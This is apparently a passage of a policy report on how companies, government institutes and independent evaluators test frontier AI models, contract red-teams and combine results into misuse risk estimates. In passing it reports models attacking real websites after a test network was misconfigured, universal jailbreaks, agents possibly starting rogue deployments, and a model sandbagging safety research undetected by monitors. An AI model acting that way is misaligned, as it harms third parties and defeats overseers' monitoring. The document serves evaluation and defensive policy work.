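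Evaluators also need time to use their access. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

In 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. The most thorough includes full expert red-teaming, sometimes with uplift studies, and can take several weeks. These timelines suggest that an evaluator with five days can run existing tests and look for obvious flaws, but will struggle to build a new scaffold or repeat a failed test.

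A longer test can delay a release, and the company may change the model while the evaluator is still testing it. One solution is for the company to provide more than one version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. The testers could develop their tests on the early versions and repeat the most important ones on the final candidates.

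### Who decides what the public reads?

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

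OpenAI published parts of its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models, versions and snapshots as confidential, and testers need written approval to publish work based on these outputs. One excerpt exempts results from generally available versions.

These terms probably affect capability results more than safeguard results. After a model's release, an evaluator can repeat a jailbreak test on the public product and publish the results. The evaluator would still need permission to publish results from a helpful-only version, because OpenAI never releases one.

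The redactions that outsiders know about seem mild. Sato, a METR staff member, listed some of the material missing from METR's GPT-5 report, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. He said the cuts hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR later negotiated better terms. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company provided its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and a wide range of non-public information, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the pressures that remained. The companies could redact their own information, and any of them could withdraw without the public finding out. METR sometimes left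 out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The companies' right to withdraw silently is probably the most serious weakness. If a fifth company had joined, seen worrying results and withdrawn, readers would still see a report on four companies.

FAR.AI, by contrast, tested finished products from outside and published a ranking of four companies' safeguards. It did this because companies usually compare a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out. METR learned far more about the companies than FAR.AI could have from outside, but avoided comparing them as FAR.AI did. The public needs both kinds of evaluator, since one body would find it hard to keep the companies' trust while publicly ranking them.

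Money is a less obvious constraint. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or by covering their use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. METR declines payment and is funded by donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so no single evaluation contract could matter much to its budget. But it accepts free access and tokens, and it can't study an unreleased model without a company's cooperation.

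METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR did in partnership with a developer. METR did the other three alone, all on models from DeepSeek or Qwen, two Chinese developers that publish many of their models' weights.

Outside evaluators can work with a company and still criticise it. In its March review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also published its disagreements, including a concern that Anthropic's alignment assessment might have missed problems because the model recognised the tests. Readers could compare the review with the report.

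### Does the contract split the tests?

A company usually hires an outside evaluator to answer a particular question. If it hires one firm to measure a model's capability and another to attack the product, neither firm has the job of finding out how much of the measured capability an attacker could get from the product.

OpenAI roughly separates capability evaluation from red-teaming. For GPT-5, it gave biology experts a helpful-only model and asked them how much the model could help a novice. It uses red-teaming to stress-test particular safeguards. Its 2026 playbook likewise recommends different set-ups for capability tests, safeguard tests and comparisons between models.

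Irregular has mostly evaluated capabilities. According to its paper *A Frontier Fortnight*, Anthropic used a scoring system Irregular developed to measure how well Claude Opus 4.5 could find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI cited Irregular's network simulations. OpenAI learned a lot about GPT-6 Astra's ability from Irregular's results, but nothing about whether a customer could use that ability.

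It is harder to tell how often red-team contractors see capability results. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5's outside capability evaluators some of its own results, but it doesn't say whether red-teamers got any. A contractor who knew from such results that Heron was strong at finding software flaws and weak at avoiding detection would know which requests to focus on.

Still, several bodies have done both kinds of test. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. The two results are more worrying together than separately, because they show that the model can sometimes complete a whole attack and that its safeguards against misuse can be bypassed.

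But those two results don't measure how likely a customer with the jailbreak would be to complete the attack. To measure that, AISI would have to run the jailbroken product on The Last Ones, but OpenAI's account describes a test on the supplied requests instead. AISI has come closer to measuring this on knowledge questions, where its universal jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy only slightly.

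SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra models with and without biological safeguards. The refusal rates from these tests showed how well the safeguards separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but not how far a determined attacker could get with a biological project.

METR has gone furthest in combining the evidence, though for a different danger. Its Frontier Risk Report examines whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR considered the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed). To assess opportunity, it drew on an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR concluded that agents could plausibly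 start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

METR could do this partly because it was assessing companies instead of running one test on one model. The same approach would work for criminals who might use Heron. An evaluator would ask what Heron could do for them, whether they would try to use it, and how much help they would get despite the safeguards.

These cases suggest that capability evaluation and red-teaming are often separate because of how the work is contracted, but that assigning both to one body doesn't connect them unless someone asks for the combined result.

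### How much access should outsiders get?

Companies have good reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work has ended. An evaluator who studies several companies' models could also accidentally carry trade secrets from one to another, and even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. In biology or hacking, a leaked record of successful attacks could help real attackers.

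Outside evaluators are plausible targets for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says it gets ongoing advice from outside security experts and tests its defences at least once a year.

The incidents at Irregular last summer did more damage. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside organisations during Irregular's hacking tests. Irregular had meant to keep the models offline but had misconfigured the network. In one case, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the real one. Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tested. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it handles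 outside testers' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards.

These incidents are a strong reason to check an evaluator's containment before giving it a dangerous model. They do little to justify withholding a model's reasoning or a company's test reports, because sharing either would not have let a model onto the internet. AISI had a similar incident at about the same time, so the problem isn't limited to private firms.

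Companies can also protect their secrets more easily than the longest lists of risks suggest. They can let evaluators work through an interface while the weights stay on company servers, or show them sensitive documents on company premises. For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, three outsiders spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Such arrangements take staff time, which a small company may find hard to spare, but a company with billions of dollars to spend on training can afford to pay someone to support its evaluators.

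Fine-tuning is more difficult. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case training experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations had the equipment or expertise. That was sensible for an experiment that assumed an attacker with a million-dollar budget. Outsiders may still have reason to retrain a closed model, since a small amount of training can be cheap and may be the only way to recover a hidden skill.

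The case for deeper access is strongest when a company plans to rely on the results. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large improvements in ability, and white-box access for the largest ones or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a system to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditors.

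The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access with minimal information would meet the Code's lowest standard, so a company might comply without letting any outsider retrain its model.

White-box access seems unnecessary for most of what the company needs to know about a closed model like Heron. With four weeks and access to the finished product, the helpful-only version and the reasoning of both, an evaluator could run the 50 tasks on each version and investigate the difference in results. If the company planned to publish the weights, the evaluator would also need to retrain the model.

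### Where the three groups differ

None of the independent evaluators reports having the power to delay a release. They can warn the company and, if their contract allows it, the public. Government institutes also test mostly by agreement, but their governments can sometimes act on what they find.

| | Companies | Government institutes | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation budget | Uneven: OpenAI spent 41 hours on one browser attack but used fixed question sets in biology | AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a cyber range; CAISI used one budget per benchmark | Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per attempt; some evaluators had a week or less with a model |
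| Safeguards setting | On for red-teaming; off for some capability tests | System-level safeguards usually off for capability tests, on for safeguard tests | Depends on access: FAR.AI had them on, Irregular off, SecureBio both |
| Retraining | OpenAI did it for gpt-oss; its framework doesn't always require it for closed models | AISI often can't retrain closed models; CAISI didn't retrain GLM-5.2 | Mostly on open models; METR reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss |
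| Misuse chains | Monitoring across conversations; OpenAI's Astra card describes no attack split between accounts | Whole attacks on cyber ranges and fraud scenarios | Active Site's laboratory trial with novices |
| Model conduct | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test it in some form | AISI simulates situations that tempt a model to do harm | Apollo tests for scheming; METR reviews companies' assessments and investigates incidents |
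| Publication | Companies choose most of what to disclose, within the law | AISI and CAISI publish assessments, some after release; the US hacking benchmark is classified | Free for tests of public products; often needs approval for unreleased models |
| Power to delay release | Company leaders make the final decision | Testing is mostly voluntary, though the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after its release | None reported |

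## Should the two tests be kept apart or joined?

A company could join the two tests by replacing them with one, in which attackers try to complete harmful tasks using the finished product. Or it could keep both tests and combine their results into a single estimate of risk. There are good reasons not to replace the tests, but few of them apply to combining the results.

### What separate tests can tell apart

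Suppose Heron's company had run only the joined test, and attackers using the finished product had completed 3 of the 50 tasks. Heron might be bad at hacking, or its safeguards might have stopped attackers who could otherwise have completed 23. The company needs to know which, because a new jailbreak would do little harm unless Heron is good at hacking.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats these as two kinds of safety case. An *inability* case is an argument that the model can't do the harm, and a *control* case is an argument that safeguards prevent it. Even specialists can confuse the two. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a Google DeepMind case presented as an inability case arguably depended on oversight of the model, which would make it a control case. A customer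 who trusted that label might remove the oversight and lose its protection.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that either result can mislead without the other. A model that answers every dangerous request may be harmless if it knows too little to help, while one that refuses them all may be very dangerous if somebody steals it. The paper considers it probably safe even to publish a model's weights if the model has no dangerous abilities and also refuses reliably. That conclusion is a little too optimistic unless the testers have also tried retraining the model.

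The helpful-only score also stays useful after safeguards fail. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak for Heron, the joined test's score of 3 becomes almost useless, but the company already knows from the helpful-only score that attackers might complete about 23 of the tasks. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that such a score is strictly a lower bound, so the company should treat 23 as a minimum.

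Practical reasons also favor keeping the tests apart. Someone who is good at building scaffolds for long tasks may be poor at finding jailbreaks. A joint team would hold the dangerous questions, the correct answers and the working jailbreaks in one place, so a single leak could give an attacker all three.

### Attackers can go around both tests

The main argument for joining the tests is that a mistake in one can distort the other without anyone noticing. If weak elicitation makes Heron look harmless, the red team's four jailbreaks look harmless too. The red team's results would not reveal the error, because the team measured whether Heron complied, not how useful its help would be to a criminal.

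Attackers may also choose a route the red team didn't test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a serious example that Anthropic found in its own systems and included in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that had vetted them couldn't have screened out even low-level threat actors.

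A red team could have spent that year attacking the public product without learning anything about this gap. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. But Anthropic hadn't considered the platforms in its February report, and it has since corrected its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

An attacker's easiest route may also involve another developer's model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that combinations of models produced harmful outputs at much higher rates than any of the models alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore assumes an attacker who has both a weak open-weight model without safeguards and a stronger closed model with safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to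 study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models.

### From red-team hours to a yearly risk

The most developed proposal for combining the results is AISI's *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025). It describes a hypothetical developer whose model is dangerous without safeguards and who wants to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a set threshold. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

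Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of the project. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to those requests from the protected model. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model gives. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled over time.

In Clymer and colleagues' setup, the red-teamers earn more when they succeed, own no shares in the developer, and lose their place if they do much worse than the others. The team that builds the safeguards never sees the requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can substitute safer ones but must justify doing so.

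The developer measures account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks. Another team finds out how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curves. It then combines the curves into one estimate, *E*(*r*), of the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

Next comes the *uplift model*, which converts this time into risk. Suppose a novice using the helpful-only model makes *Q* requests a day and has a chance *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) of succeeding after *t* days. With safeguards, the novice needs extra time to reach the same chance:

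*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

For example, say a novice makes 5 requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards adds 70 days, the novice reaches a 10% chance only after 90 days. If 50% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 90 days, the safeguards cut the number who reach a 10% chance by 90%, even though a patient novice can still break them.

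To get the yearly risk *R*, the developer averages the chance of success over how long people persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage from each success, *D*:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* once for the protected model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the risk that releasing the model adds.

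### What happens when the safeguards weaken?

The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, the red team keeps working, for months if necessary, and can search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks as a criminal would. If the estimated risk is rising toward the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

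To see whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The developer would have about two months to spare.

This margin depends on the harm developing slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra typically completed AISI's hardest cyber range in less than a day, so a developer worried about hacking can't wait a month. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet work for threats that develop quickly. Heron's company could combine results in the same way, but would need to detect and block a new jailbreak within hours.

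### Which inputs are guesses?

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| How long novices persist | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the helpful-only model | Expert judgement, using capability evaluations |
| Requests per day | Expert judgement, using capability evaluations |
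| Time needed to get past safeguards | Red-team results, adjusted and extrapolated |

Only the last of the seven inputs is mostly a measurement. If the experts guess 10 attempts a year and the true number is 100, the estimated risk is too low by a factor of ten, however good the red team was. The method is more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards on the same model, because the number of attempts and the damage per success then affect both estimates equally.

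Clymer and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and list six assumptions, "some of which are false". One is that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, but a capable model might also attract people who would never have tried without it. They reply that a developer can choose cautious values throughout, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

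Even the measured input can go out of date quickly. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The system matched or beat the best human result on all 24 combinations of question and classifier in 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Criminals don't have Anthropic's system, but if they get something similar, a curve based on human effort will make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

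The example case also assumes that the model behaves in testing as it will after release, partly because models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. A developer couldn't rely on that now, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic objection, which is that AI researchers' safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that testers found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in a safety case like a form to approve a decision already made. AISI's example partly avoids this because testing continues after release and can force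 the developer to act. But it barely covers earlier choices, such as whether to filter dangerous material out of the training data.

AISI describes the example as one of several paths. A developer could instead argue that its model is too weak to need safeguards, or work to make society more resilient to attacks.

### A company that combines the evidence in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses capabilities and safeguards together across the whole company, including models used only internally. Anthropic rates each risk in words, describing the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

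Anthropic says it is hard to convert test scores into real-world risk because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and its tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. These are good reasons not to publish a precise number. But two people can both accept a phrase like "very low" while imagining risks that differ by a factor of a hundred, a disagreement that a number would expose.

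Putting the evidence in one document doesn't guarantee a sound argument either. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. But a company-wide assessment can include evidence that neither test produces. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

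### An illustration with invented numbers

Imagine that 1,000 people a year try to use Heron for a serious crime. Of these, 2% get past its safeguards, and 30% of those succeed. All the figures in this illustration are invented.

| Situation | Calculation | Successful crimes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses Heron | 1,000 × 2% × 30% | 6 |
| The same, but weak elicitation puts success at 10% | 1,000 × 2% × 10% | 2 (an underestimate) |
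| 200 of the 1,000 use an unguarded open-weight model, with 20% success | 200 × 20% | 40 |
| The other 800 still use Heron | 800 × 2% × 30% | 4.8 |

With weak elicitation, the company expects 2 crimes when the true number is 6, even though the red team's 2% figure is correct in both cases.

The open-weight model accounts for 40 of the roughly 45 crimes, although it is less capable than Heron and only a fifth of the criminals use it. A criminal has a 0.6% chance of success with Heron and a 20% chance with the open model. If all 1,000 criminals realized this and switched to the open model, there would be 200 crimes. Halving the 2% for Heron would prevent only 2.4 of the 45 crimes.

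Whether Heron's company should count the 40 depends on the decision it faces. They aren't part of Heron's marginal risk if another company has already released the open model. If the open model is a version of Heron whose weights the company plans to publish, the 40 are the main drawback of publishing. A government deciding how to protect the public needs the total in either case.

### Why can't a company just multiply its two scores?

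A company can't get the risk in this calculation by multiplying its capability score by its attack success rate. Heron solved 46% of its tasks. If 2% of attacks on it succeeded, the product would be about 0.9%, but this isn't the probability of anything useful. The 46% is a share of test tasks, and the 2% is a share of attacks, many of which may come from the same persistent person. The correct inputs are the share of people who get past the safeguards and the share of those people who go on to commit the crime.

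The people who get past the safeguards are also unusual. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are skilled and would succeed 60% of the time with Heron's full help, while the other 900 would succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate is 10.5%, so if 20 people get past the safeguards, multiplying 20 by the average gives about 2 crimes. But if 19 of those 20 are skilled, the expected number is about 11. Multiplying the averages underestimates the risk fivefold in this example because the skill that helps someone find a jailbreak also helps them use the answers.

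A jailbreak may also make the model worse at the task. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss varies with the model and the kind of question, so a company can't account for it by applying one standard reduction to its helpful-only score.

Heron's company could instead run each of the 50 tasks ten times on the finished product with a working jailbreak. At the $10 a run that AISI paid, this would cost about $5,000. It would replace one of the worst guesses in the calculation with a measurement, though the company would still have to estimate how many people try and how many find a jailbreak.

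### Four cheaper remedies

A full model like AISI's takes a lot of expert time, and a small developer may not be able to build one. Four smaller changes would fix much of the problem.

Developers should report capability curves, which show how the score changes with the token budget, so that anyone estimating risk can use the score at the attacker's budget. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on The Last Ones by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. They propose a common threshold for stronger safeguards: any reliable sign that a model can complete the whole attack within 100 million tokens, using a fixed scaffold.

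One lucky run can trigger the threshold, even though Anterola and colleagues' statistical test is supposed to prevent this. The test only requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, which is true after a single success, so Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts would be enough. That may be acceptable for an early warning, but it is stricter than they seem to intend.

Both teams should assume the same attacker in their threat models. If Heron's capability team assumes a criminal with $3,000 and its red team assumes one who gives up after an afternoon, nobody can combine their results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for turning capability evaluations, red-teaming, uplift studies and incident reports into one risk estimate. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies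 the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The estimates are very uncertain, but publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

Anterola and colleagues tried something similar for a model like Claude Mythos Preview. For each route to harm, they multiplied the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm caused. They then added up the routes and subtracted the harm that would happen without AI. On their central figures, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year. The estimates rest on the researchers' own guesses, so they are more useful for showing what to measure than as a forecast. For biology, the researchers concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

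One person at the company should be accountable for the estimate of total risk and have the authority to order another test. At Heron's company, that person would probably have started by ordering the missing test of the product on the 50 tasks. They would also be responsible for routes that belong to neither team, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms. Because they would be under pressure to produce a low number, the rule that red-teamers shouldn't own shares in the developer makes sense for them too, and outsiders should review the estimate.

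**Retesting after changes.** Testers should record the exact version of the model, scaffold and safeguards behind each result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends this so that customers who build on a model can tell when a result no longer applies. A new tool or a larger token budget should prompt another capability evaluation, and a new jailbreak or a changed classifier should prompt more red-teaming. Testers should then update the overall estimate with the new result. Automated red-teaming that takes two days makes retesting practical even for small updates.

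The company should also retest when it gives a new group of people access. The classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off from the start, so retesting only after changes to the model would not have caught the problem.
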